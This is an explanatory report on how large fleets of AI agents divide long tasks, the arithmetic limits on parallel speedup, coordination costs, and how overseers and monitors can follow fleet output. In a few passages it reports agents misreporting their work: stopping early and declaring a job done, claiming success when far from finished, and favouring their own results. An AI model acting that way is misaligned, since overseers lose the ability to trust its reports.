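# Dividing very long tasks among large fleets of AI agents, and who oversees them

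## Fleets of AI agents and the tasks they are given

A fleet of AI agents is a group of programs, each running on a language model, that work at the same time towards one goal. In 2026, companies assigned fleets to write a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) and computer-checked mathematical proofs. These fleets ranged from 16 agents to about 10,000. A fleet can take days to finish a job that people had expected to take years, if the job can be split into parts that agents can work on side by side. A fleet also produces code and messages much faster than the people responsible for it can read them.

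### One agent, then five

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. The tools are ordinary computer functions, such as running a command or editing a file. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set the loop out formally. The agent starts with a history that holds only the description of its task. The model reads the history and picks an action. The environment, say a computer's file system, returns an observation, perhaps an error message. Both go onto the end of the history:

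new history = old history + (action, observation)

Then the model reads the new history and picks again. The history cannot grow indefinitely, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The text that fits is the agent's context, and engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Suppose five agents have to build a small program that reads a year of bank statements and shows where the money went. One agent, the planner, divides the goal into tasks and assigns them to the other four, the workers. One worker writes the code that reads the banks' files, another writes the code that sorts payments into categories, a third writes the code that draws the monthly charts, and the fourth writes tests. The harness is the ordinary software that starts all five agents, gives them their tools, and passes messages and files between them.

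A harness can be simple. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes one used at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A short loop started a new session whenever an agent finished a task, and there was no planner. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system (software that records and merges everyone's changes) forced the second to pick another. Larger fleets need more infrastructure. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a single shared computer reached its limits at about 100 agents, when more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the computer ran out of memory, disk space or processing capacity. For 1,000 agents, Anthropic gave each one its own lightweight virtual machine and let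 them claim tasks and share notes through a common database.

The five agents in the example cannot all start at once, because the planner first has to decide how the program stores each payment's date, amount and payee. A dependency graph is a diagram of such constraints, with an arrow from each part to the parts that must wait for it. Here, arrows run from the payment format to the file reader, the sorting rules, the charts and the tests. No arrows connect those four parts, so four workers can build them at the same time. Each of the four also has an arrow to the last step, which is joining the pieces and running the tests on the whole program. Most of the fleet has nothing to do during the first and last steps.

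When agents wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for a computer to check, the platform Prove2Me kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of the dependencies and duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University laboratory.

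### Why one agent struggles with a very long task

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote in March 2026 that the usual upper limit on context was about a million tokens and that test results were often better below 200,000. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. The agents on the first Fermat run produced about six billion tokens, according to Anthropic, enough to fill a million-token context about 6,000 times.

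When a history outgrows the limit, the harness can have the agent summarise it and continue from the summary. Each summary loses some information. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes how an unusual requirement or a "don't do X" instruction can be lost this way, so that the agent drifts from its original goal. The article lists two more problems with agents that work for a long time in a single context. They stop early and report the job as done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, and they favour their own results when checking them.

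Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran into some of this when it first tried to build a browser. Lin recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a single agent with a plan for the whole project wrote good code in small pieces, but lost track of its work and kept claiming success when it was far from finished. Lin later offered an explanation in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. A lone agent has to hold both the details and the wider goal in one context, and it ends up neglecting one of them. When planning and coding are split between agents, the planner's context stays clear of detail and each worker can use its whole context for one narrow job. Lin suspects that this division helps fleets more than working in parallel does. The experiment in the same article doesn't separate the two effects, because it compared an older fleet with a newer one.

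Dividing the work also saves time, because an agent writes its tokens one after another. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need almost two years of nonstop writing to produce six billion tokens, while dozens of agents took 11 days. A single agent might have needed fewer tokens, since some went on coordination and failed attempts, but hardly few enough to finish as quickly.

A single agent has an advantage over a team on any task that fits comfortably in its context, because it has seen everything that has happened so far. Team members have to compress what they know into messages, which loses information, as Kim and colleagues point out. Anthropic advises customers that most ordinary coding tasks do not need a panel of agents.

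### Three uses of many agents

Accounts of large fleets often run together three quite different reasons for adding agents.

One way to use a fleet of agents is to divide a task into parts. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives the example of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which its developer Jarred Sumner moved from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents translated the old code in parallel, file by file. The new code was about 750,000 lines long and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. The work took eleven days from the first change to the merge. Bun was already split into separate files with tests, so much of the dividing was done before any agent started. In a divided task, every part has to be right and the parts have to fit together.

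A fleet can also make many attempts at the same problem when only one needs to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) report that a single agent cleared one of the games in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, in 9.4% of trials. With *p* = 0.094 and *k* = 3, the formula gives 26%, close to the 25.9% they calculated for three separate agents.

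Three agents that could read each other's findings cleared the same game 90% of the time. They had no planner and no assigned parts. Each worked on the whole problem, and a discovery by one helped the others progress. Over all 25 games, it took 33 separate agents to match the success rate of five that communicated. The trials used an older model that failed most of the games with or without communication, and all the full solutions by the teams of five came from four games. Park and colleagues also found that agents benefited from communicating only if they had a large enough computing budget to make up for the computation used in communicating, and some measure of progress, such as a game level cleared, to tell a good idea from a bad one. On a set of command-line tasks where the available feedback might not rank half-finished solutions reliably, two communicating agents did no better than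 two separate attempts.

The remaining use is checking, where some agents review what others produce. Using a separate reviewer avoids an agent's preference for its own work. Sumner's fleet had two reviewers on every file. At Cursor, Lin tried reviewers that saw a worker's full record, only its output, or only the finished code, and reviewers running on different models. No single kind caught everything, but different kinds together caught more, and a review cost much less than the work itself.

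Most large projects combine these uses. Bun combined division with checking. The largest fleet of the year relied heavily on repeated attempts. It worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how researchers gave some groups of agents versions of the question that would lead to a proof, and gave other groups versions that would lead to a disproof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later shared each group's most useful insights with the others. So a count of 10,000 agents does not mean that researchers divided the problem into 10,000 parts.

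### Four ways to connect them

In the bank-statement program, the worker on the file reader might discover that one bank leaves out the payee's name, which the sorting rules need. What happens next depends on how the agents can communicate.

If the agents are independent, the worker on the sorting rules hears nothing, and the gap shows up only when something collects the finished pieces. In a central arrangement, the first worker tells the planner, which tells the second. In a peer-to-peer arrangement, there is no planner, and any agent can tell any other directly. In a mixed arrangement, the planner still assigns the tasks, but some workers can also talk to each other.

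Kim and colleagues compared all four with a single agent that had the same total computing budget as each team. The overhead below is the number of extra turns a team took, as a percentage of the single agent's turns. The last two columns show the change in score on two of the study's six sets of tasks.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Overhead | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
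|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent with a collector only | 58% | +57% | −70.0% |
| Central | The planner with each worker | 285% | +80.8% | −50.3% |
| Peer to peer | Every agent with every other | 263% | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Mixed | The planner with each worker, and some workers with each other | 515% | +73.1% | −39.1% |

The task made far more difference than the arrangement of the agents. In the financial work, agents could search company filings and news at the same time, while a lone agent ran out of turns before it had searched widely enough. Making an item in Minecraft, a building game, takes a few steps that depend on each other. To craft a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A central team gave one agent the recipe, another the job of checking what materials were available, and a third the crafting. Only the third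 job was necessary, since every agent could already see the materials. The models in this study date from 2025 and earlier and are well behind current ones, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold today, but the reason for the contrast between the tasks doesn't depend on the models' age.

Large fleets rarely match one row of the table exactly. Carlini's 16 agents were peers, but they coordinated through files rather than messages. Cursor also began with peers, then moved to a tree. In the tree, a planner can appoint other planners for parts of its area, and workers report only to the planners above them. The 1,000-agent fleet was mixed, with one lead, 999 helpers and a database open to all of them.

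### The scale reached in 2026

Four projects mark out the range:

- 16 agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks, as Carlini reports.
- Hundreds of agents worked for about a week on a web browser, which Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes and Fortune (2026) covered.
- 1,000 agents reproduced the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, by Martin's account.
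- About 10,000 agents made up the group that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem some 88 hours after the work began, a result that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reported.

These figures count agents that exist at the same time. Totals over a whole project are much higher, because the harness keeps replacing agents that have finished. The compiler project ran 16 agents at a time but used nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with an empty context. Fleets of moderate size are now an ordinary product, and subscribers to Anthropic's coding tool can start tens to hundreds of agents from a single request.

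### Two questions about any long task

Giving a task to a fleet of agents raises the questions of whether the task can be divided and who can oversee the result. Dividing the work became a problem halfway through the compiler project. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes, until Carlini found a way to give each agent different files. Oversight is difficult partly because the agents produce so much to read. During the Navier–Stokes work they sent 2.7 million messages, by OpenAI's count, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 7,500 hours to read them.

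How a task divides determines much of what an overseer can see. If each worker has a separate part, it submits its change whole, and a reviewer knows which agent wrote the change and can test it alone. In Cursor's design, the worker also sends its planner a note on what it did and any concerns, and every change passes through version control, where Lin says collisions first become visible. A monitor, meaning software that reviews what agents do and raises alarms or blocks actions, can be placed at such a point. If the parts depend heavily on each other, agents have to settle matters among themselves as they work, and the reasons for a decision are scattered across many agents' histories, which no single person or monitor has read in full.

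Dividing a task cleanly also hides problems in how the parts fit together. A worker that knows only its own part cannot tell whether that part fits the rest, and neither can a reviewer who looks only at that part. After dividing the kernel, Carlini still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

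## How much of a task can run at the same time

Some parts of a task have to wait for others, which limits how much sooner a fleet can finish than a single agent. This would be true even if coordination were perfect, with every message arriving instantly, no agent misreading one, and no two agents ever changing the same file. Computer scientists worked out how to calculate this limit in the 1960s and 1970s, for machines with many processors, and the same arithmetic applies to agents.

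### Amdahl's law

Suppose one agent would need 20 hours to build the bank-statement program from the previous section. It spends one hour deciding how the program stores payments, four and a half hours on each of the four middle parts, and one hour joining the pieces and testing them. The first and last hours are serial, meaning that no other work can happen alongside them. Four workers can build the middle parts at the same time, finishing 18 hours of work in 4.5, so the fleet needs 6.5 hours in all. Speedup is the time one agent needs divided by the time the fleet needs, which here is 20/6.5, or about 3.1.

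For the general case, call *p* the share of the work that agents can do side by side, and set one agent's total time to 1. The serial part takes 1 − *p* however many agents there are, and *N* agents do the rest in *p*/*N*. The speedup is therefore

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If a fraction *p* of a task can be split evenly among *N* agents working at the same time, the speedup is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*), which approaches 1/(1 − *p*) as *N* grows. With *p* = 0.95, 19 agents finish the task 10 times faster than one agent would, a thousand finish it 19.6 times faster, and no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times faster.

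| Parallel share | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91.0 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |

The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for "housekeeping", or moving and managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. A machine built for a single purpose might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it to a third, so parallel processing could make the machine at most five to seven times faster. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel hardware was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much. A fleet of agents would likewise need a faster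 model or quicker tests to shorten the steps that can't be divided among more agents.

### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on 1,024 processors and reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. The serial share was 0.4% to 0.8%, which under Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to about 110 to 200. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) explained the difference. Outside academic research, people with a bigger machine almost always run a bigger problem, using a finer grid or simulating more steps, and keep the running time about the same. The parallel part grows with the machine, while serial work such as loading the program takes as long as before.

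Gustafson therefore measured the shares of running time that the parallel machine spends on serial work, *s′*, and on parallel work, *p′*. A single processor would take *s′* + *p′N* times as long to do the same job, and this ratio is the scaled speedup. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 agents runs for 20 hours, with one hour of serial work. It does 1 + 19 × 1,000 = 19,001 agent-hours of work, so the scaled speedup is about 950. Amdahl's formula gives the same result, because the serial hour is only 0.005% of the time a single agent would need. Both laws give the same speedup for any one run, but Amdahl's assumes that the task stays fixed as the fleet grows, while Gustafson's assumes that the running time does.

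Gustafson's reply applies to a project if its owner wants more of the result, not just the same result sooner. A company that has agents check 50 software libraries for security flaws could use ten times the fleet to check 500 in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats human judgement as the serial share, recommends this use of agents for routine work. Taking on more work doesn't help someone who wants one particular program translated by Friday. The added work also has to fall in the parallel part. If each added piece makes joining the pieces take longer, the serial part grows too, and the scaled speedup is smaller than Gustafson's formula gives.

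### Work and the critical path

One hundred agents can't finish the bank-statement program in the 2.2 hours that Amdahl's formula predicts, because each of the four middle parts takes a worker four and a half hours. The formula assumes that the parallel work splits into as many equal shares as there are agents, but most projects can't be divided that finely or evenly.

Two numbers deal with this. The work, T₁, is the total time one agent would take to do every part in turn: here, 20 hours. The critical path, T∞, is the longest chain of parts that must be done one after another: here 1 + 4.5 + 1, or 6.5 hours. It is also the time that an unlimited number of agents would need. Write T(N) for the time that *N* agents need. It can't be less than T₁/N, because *N* agents do at most *N* hours of work in an hour, and it can't be less than T∞. Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General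 Arithmetic Expressions*, supplied a limit from above:

T(N) ≤ T∞ + (T₁ − T∞)/N

Brent proved this for arithmetic operations of equal length. Lecture notes from MIT (2024) use an argument that extends to ordinary projects, provided the harness never leaves an agent idle while some part is ready to start. Whenever an agent is idle, every part that can start has already started, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. The periods with any agent idle can therefore last at most T∞ hours in total. In the worst case, the fleet completes only T∞ hours of work in that time, and all *N* agents working at once do the rest in (T₁ − T∞)/*N* hours.

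A project with 1,000 agent-hours of work and a 40-hour critical path would take 100 agents at most 40 + 960/100 = 49.6 hours. A thousand agents would need at most 40 + 960/1,000, or about 41.0 hours. The extra 900 agents save less than ten hours, and no fleet can finish in under 40, so the speedup can't exceed 1,000/40 = 25. A fleet much smaller than 25 can keep nearly all its agents busy, but agents in a much larger one will spend most of their time waiting. The MIT notes also show that a harness that starts whatever is ready takes at most twice as long as the best possible schedule. Someone who already has plenty of agents will usually gain more by shortening the critical path than by perfecting the schedule.

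Course notes from the University of Washington connect this to Amdahl's formula by equating the serial share with T∞/T₁, which is 4% in the example. With that share and 100 agents, the formula again gives 49.6 hours. But it assumes that all the other agents are idle during the serial part, whereas in most projects some can work alongside the longest chain. The time Amdahl's formula gives as the best case is therefore the worst case for a project with a known dependency graph.

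A planner rarely knows the critical path before the work begins, but the duration of a finished run sets an upper limit on its length. The 1,000-agent Fermat run took 28.7 hours, so the critical path for those agents to reproduce that existing proof was at most 28.7 hours.

### Problems believed to resist parallel solution

Some problems seem to have a long critical path whichever way anyone attacks them. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) sets out the theory. The class P contains the problems that one computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is highly parallel if a feasible number of processors can solve it in a time bounded by a power of the logarithm of that size. For an input of a million items, this means tens or hundreds of steps, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The P-complete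 problems are the hardest in P, in the sense that a highly parallel method for any one of them would yield such a method for every problem in P. The standard example is working out the final output of a diagram of logic gates from its inputs, where each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it.

Most researchers believe that no P-complete problem has a highly parallel solution. Greenlaw and colleagues had evidence for this but no proof, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) assumes it. Liu and colleagues compare a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total effort. Many people can work on the easy puzzles at the same time, but in the hard one each number depends on others. They suggest that simulating colliding particles, making a sequence of decisions and answering mathematical questions are all serial in this way.

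We can learn little from this theory about whether a fleet can help with a particular project, because it describes how solution times grow as inputs get larger, and it deals with the worst inputs. Liu and colleagues grant that a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. The standard for "highly parallel" is also far stricter than any manager would set. If one processor needs *n*³ steps and a parallel method needs *n*², the method doesn't meet the standard, but at *n* = 1,000 it is a thousand times faster. A fleet can also do serial computation, since each of its agents works step by step. The Navier–Stokes agents answered a hard mathematical question by working in parallel, but they still needed days.

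### One to five agents on twenty subtasks

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how close agents come to Amdahl's limit. Teams of one to five agents worked on small programming projects of twenty subtasks each. Each subtask was a single Python function in its own file, with tests written beforehand. The projects were a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing vector graphics. All agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

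Each project had three versions. In the highly parallel version, two subtasks formed a chain and the other eighteen were independent. The mixed version had a chain of ten, and the highly serial version had a chain of sixteen. In the mathematical library, for instance, the chain went from adding two numbers to summing a list, then to the mean and the variance, and each function called the one before it. The harness did not let an agent claim a subtask until everything that subtask depended on was complete.

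In one experiment, the harness assigned all the subtasks in advance and gave each chain of subtasks to a single agent. As expected, highly parallel projects sped up the most, mixed ones less, and highly serial ones hardly at all. For the highly parallel projects, Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to 1.8 with two agents and 3.6 with five. The teams fell significantly short of these limits, with a typical speedup of 2.19 across team sizes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude's teams were not significantly below the limit.

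That limit is a little too low for these projects. In the mixed version, one agent can work through the chain of ten while another does the ten free subtasks. If all subtasks take equally long, two agents finish twice as fast as one, but Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only 1.33. So a team that matches the formula may still be wasting time.

In the other experiment the agents chose their own subtasks and agreed among themselves who would do what.

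| Median over the runs | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Slowest agent's lag behind the average, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means that the typical self-organised team took longer than one agent alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished files, and tried to write functions before the functions they relied on existed. In one run, three agents claimed the first subtask in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to three decimal places while another had settled on two. Self-organised teams also sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. They had more rounds in which agents talked but completed nothing.

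Letting agents choose their own tasks did help with slow members, because when the harness fixed the assignments, nobody could take over from an agent that was running late. The lag was worst where tasks formed a long chain, with a median of 3.91 seconds in mixed projects against 1.73 in highly parallel ones. Assigning the work in advance also didn't prevent waste on serial projects, where teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent for a speedup of 1.13. In one Gemini team on a mixed project, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and many of these were an idle agent offering help or congratulations to the one still working.

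The harness enforced the dependencies, so speedup was bound to be limited. The additional speedup the agents lost is more informative, and the published figures probably understate that loss for self-organised teams, because the researchers repeated runs that ran out of rounds and left out those that kept failing. Self-organised teams needed 91 such repeats and pre-assigned teams needed none. The agents also declared their own subtasks complete, without an independent check that the tests passed. The experiments used at most five agents and specified every dependency in advance, so they are weak evidence about a fleet of a thousand agents that has to discover dependencies as it works.

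### Does a serial part make a large fleet useless?

Practically every project includes some work that must be done in sequence, but that alone is far from enough to show that large fleets are useless.

By Amdahl's formula, *N* agents reach at least half of the ideal *N*-fold speedup if the serial share of the task, the part that can't be divided, is no more than 1/(*N* − 1). This is a demanding limit, about 0.1% for 1,000 agents and 0.01% for 10,000. With a serial share of 5%, most of a thousand agents are redundant, since a hundred would already give a speedup of 16.8 out of a maximum of 20. Even so, a twentyfold speedup turns a year of work into about two and a half weeks. Agents that can't shorten the job may still be useful for repeated attempts, for checking, or for a bigger version of the task.

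Another problem with the argument is that the serial share depends on how someone divides the task and isn't fixed by the task itself. Greenlaw and colleagues give the example of sorting a list. Suppose the list has 1,000 items. An obvious plan is to have each processor sort a portion and then merge the sorted portions in pairs. One processor has to go through all 1,000 items in the last merge, so using more than about ten processors gains little. A different plan uses a million processors to compare every item with every other at the same time, then counts how many items each one beats. The count takes about ten rounds of adding in pairs and gives the item's place in the list, so no merging is needed. The critical path drops from roughly 1,000 steps to about ten, but the plan makes a million comparisons where the ordinary method needs around 10,000. Brent's paper gives a similar result for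 long formulas. A formula with 1,024 terms nested inside each other looks like a chain of 1,023 operations, but with enough processors a rearranged version takes about 40 steps.

Agents can also start a part early by guessing the result of the part before it. Suppose a task is a chain of ten one-hour parts, all started at once by different agents, and each agent after the first guesses correctly 80% of the time. Redoing a part after a wrong guess adds an hour, so the chain takes 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 hours on average, compared with ten hours if each agent waited for the part before it. This assumes that agents notice a wrong guess at once and that redoing one part is enough to fix the error.

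In practice both assumptions can fail. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), agents built on a small model, GPT-5 mini, wrote each of 28 Python projects under different arrangements, from the same blueprint of files and functions. With one agent per file, all starting at once, the ten small projects took 806 seconds on average, against 800 for a single agent, and cost 44% more. The 18 larger projects got faster, from 2,756 seconds to 1,771, but cost 60% more. Agents that wrote related files at the same time often disagreed about how the files should connect, and had to rewrite them. In a third arrangement, each file waited until the files it relied on were complete. The larger projects then took 1,315 seconds, cost 35% less than with a single agent, and passed 34.1% of their tests, compared with 23.3% when all the agents started at once. This arrangement also gave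 closely related files to the same agent, so waiting doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Guessing works badly when nobody can predict the earlier result. An experiment that takes a week adds a week to the critical path, and a fleet that wants to avoid waiting has to prepare for every outcome. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no experiments, and each result decides which experiment comes next. Running them all in the first week would mean running every possible follow-up as well, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments instead of ten. Covering two steps a week, by running each step's experiment alongside both possible follow-ups, would take 15 experiments and five weeks, which may be a reasonable tradeoff. Liu and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in neural networks, where a network can often have fewer layers only if each layer is exponentially wider. Preparing for every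 outcome also requires knowing the possible follow-ups in advance. Sometimes an experiment shows that people were asking the wrong question, and then none of the prepared follow-ups is useful.

### A migration, a novel and a clinical trial

A software migration divides well, even though a program's files constantly call each other. The old program already determines what each file has to do, so an agent can translate one file without waiting for the others. This is a large part of why hundreds of agents could work on Bun at once. The serial steps are writing the translation rules at the start, joining and testing the files at the end, and getting a person's approval if it is required. Switching to the new system can take longer than all of these. For example, a company that moves its payroll to new software may want to run both versions side by side through the end of a month, and adding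 agents won't shorten that period.

It is harder to say how much of the work on a novel can run at the same time. At 100 tokens a second, one agent can write 100,000 words in about 22 minutes, and thirty agents with a shared outline could do it in under a minute, so drafting takes up little of the total time. An author writing chapter five may find that a minor character is more interesting than the hero, which should change every later chapter. Thirty agents writing at once can't use that discovery until the next draft. The critical path of a novel is mostly a series of drafts, in which someone reads the whole book, decides what is wrong with it and starts again. A fleet shortens each round but probably doesn't reduce the number of rounds by much. If an editor wanted a choice of novels, the fleet could write thirty complete ones.

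A clinical trial is the clearest case of the three. Suppose design and approval take six months, recruiting patients takes twelve, following the last patient takes another twelve, and analysis takes six. If agents eliminated the time spent on the first and last stages, the trial would still take 24 months instead of 36, a speedup of 1.5. Doctors already treat the patients side by side, and more hospitals could shorten the recruiting, but the follow-up takes a year because the drug's effects take that long to appear. A company with a large fleet might prepare trials of ten drugs at once, as Gustafson would suggest. It might also look for an early sign in the blood that predicts the later outcome, and stop following patients after a month. That would shorten the critical path by eleven months, but the trial would be measuring the blood sign, and someone would have to show separately that patients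 with the sign do better a year later.

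## What coordination costs as a team grows

The limits in the previous section apply even to agents that coordinate perfectly. Real teams spend time dividing the work, explaining it to each other, waiting, and making the results fit together. The time spent on coordination tends to rise as a team grows, sometimes so fast that adding members delays the project.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification, but he gave three reasons for it. Newcomers have to learn the project, which takes time from the people already working on it. Someone has to divide the work again among more people, which wastes some half-finished work. A larger team also has to spend more time keeping its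 members informed.

Brooks's law is mainly about projects that are close to their deadline, when newcomers don't have enough time left to make up for the time spent training them. Suppose five programmers have ten person-months of work left, so they need two more months. Their manager hires five more people, and each experienced programmer spends a month training one of them, so nobody makes any progress that month. If redividing the work adds two person-months, the ten programmers then need another 1.2 months, and the project finishes after 2.2 months instead of two. With 40 person-months left, the same hiring would have shortened the project from eight months to 5.2, with one month for training and 4.2 months for ten people to finish 42 person-months of work.

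The work of keeping a team informed depends on who has to talk to whom. A team of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each a possible channel of communication. Ten members have 45 channels and a thousand have 499,500. If the thousand form a tree instead, in which every member except the one at the top reports to one superior, 999 links are enough, but messages have further to travel. In a tree of 1,000 agents where each planner directs ten others, a message between two workers in different branches may have to pass through five planners, and each of them may shorten it. The formula for pairs also counts channels that nobody needs, since most members never have to talk to most of the others if the work divides well.

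### The Universal Scalability Law

Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, combined the costs of waiting and of staying consistent in a formula called the Universal Scalability Law. It gives the output of *N* members as a multiple of one member's output:

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The constant α stands for contention, the share of the work for which members have to queue. They might be waiting for a planner that handles one request at a time, or for access to a shared file, as happened in an early fleet at Cursor. The constant β stands for the work of keeping members consistent with each other, such as checking their own work against everyone else's changes. β is multiplied by *N*(*N* − 1), which is twice the number of pairs of members.

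If β is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with α as the serial share, and output levels off as the team grows. If β is above zero, output eventually falls. The table uses illustrative values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.0005.

| Members | Output with waiting only (β = 0) | Output with both costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 44 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 6.5 |
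| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1.8 |

With these values, output peaks at the square root of (1 − α)/β, or about 44 members. Suppose one member could do a job in 1,000 hours. Each extra member then adds half an hour of reconciling to the schedule. The 44th member saves slightly more than half an hour by taking a share of the work, but the 45th saves slightly less, so the 45th and every later member delay the project.

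With the same α, output would peak at 1,000 members only if β were about one in a million. Even then, the team would produce only 19 times as much as one member, because waiting alone limits it to 20 times. A very large fleet is only worthwhile if both α and β are tiny.

Engineers estimate α and β by measuring output at several sizes and fitting the curve. The values depend on how the work is organised, so a better division of the project would change them. The formula also assumes that every member has to stay consistent with every other, which suits processors sharing a memory better than people or agents working on separate parts. Unlike Amdahl's law, though, it includes a cost that grows with the number of pairs, so it can explain why a team might be slower than a single member, as the typical self-organised team was in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments.

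### What happens in teams of programmers

Open-source software projects keep a public record of every change. Researchers have used these records to check whether output per person falls as teams grow, and have reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, counted commits (saved sets of changes) in five-day periods across 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. On average, commits rose as the number of active developers to the power of 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. The effect varied a lot between projects and disappeared when more than 30 to 50 developers were active.

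They suggested that one person's change prompts changes by others. They also pointed out that a few people make most of the commits in a typical project, and that a larger group is more likely to include one of them. In that case the larger group produces more even though working together makes no one more productive. Deadlines might also explain some of the pattern, since more people may contribute just before a release and each may work harder.

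Scholtes and colleagues disputed the finding in 2016. They studied 58 popular projects, each with at least 50 developers, and measured how many characters each change altered, because commits differ in size. They counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as part of the team. Output per active developer scaled as team size to the power of −0.36, falling about 22% with each doubling, according to Maillart and Sornette's reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016). Team size explained only 8% of the variation. Maillart and Sornette objected that averages are misleading when a few people do most of the work. They also noted that Scholtes and colleagues had looked only at large projects, and that their own study had found little or no gain in projects of that size.

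The choice of projects matters a great deal because most projects are tiny. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) counted nearly 96,000 active GitHub projects with two to four developers, but only 28 with more than 870. They therefore sampled 201 projects across the whole range of sizes and measured output in eight ways, including commits, lines of code and code complexity. Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures. By their coefficients, doubling a team reduced output per person by 13% to 21%. The reduction was 22% to 30% when they compared teams whose members edited the code of the same number of colleagues and made the same share of their edits to other people's code.

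Developers who edited the code of more colleagues tended to produce more, and among small teams, the larger ones had more of these connections. A study dominated by small projects could therefore find that size raises output when connections are the real reason. Gote and colleagues conjecture that this is why earlier studies disagreed. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) cites a study that fits this conjecture, since it covered only projects with fewer than 20 contributors and found output growing faster than the team. Scholtes co-wrote the 2022 study, so it isn't an entirely independent assessment of the dispute.

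None of these results shows a team's total output falling. If doubling a team cuts output per person by 13% to 21%, the whole team still produces 58% to 74% more. The studies compare existing projects, and projects where growth caused problems may have stopped growing. They also don't test what happens when a manager adds people to a late project, which was Brooks's subject.

Splitting a team across sites can slow its work. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) examined about 7,200 software change requests in two departments of Lucent, a telephone equipment company. In one department, changes took an average of 5 days when everyone involved was at the same site and 12.7 days when they were at different sites. In the other, the averages were 7 and 18 days.

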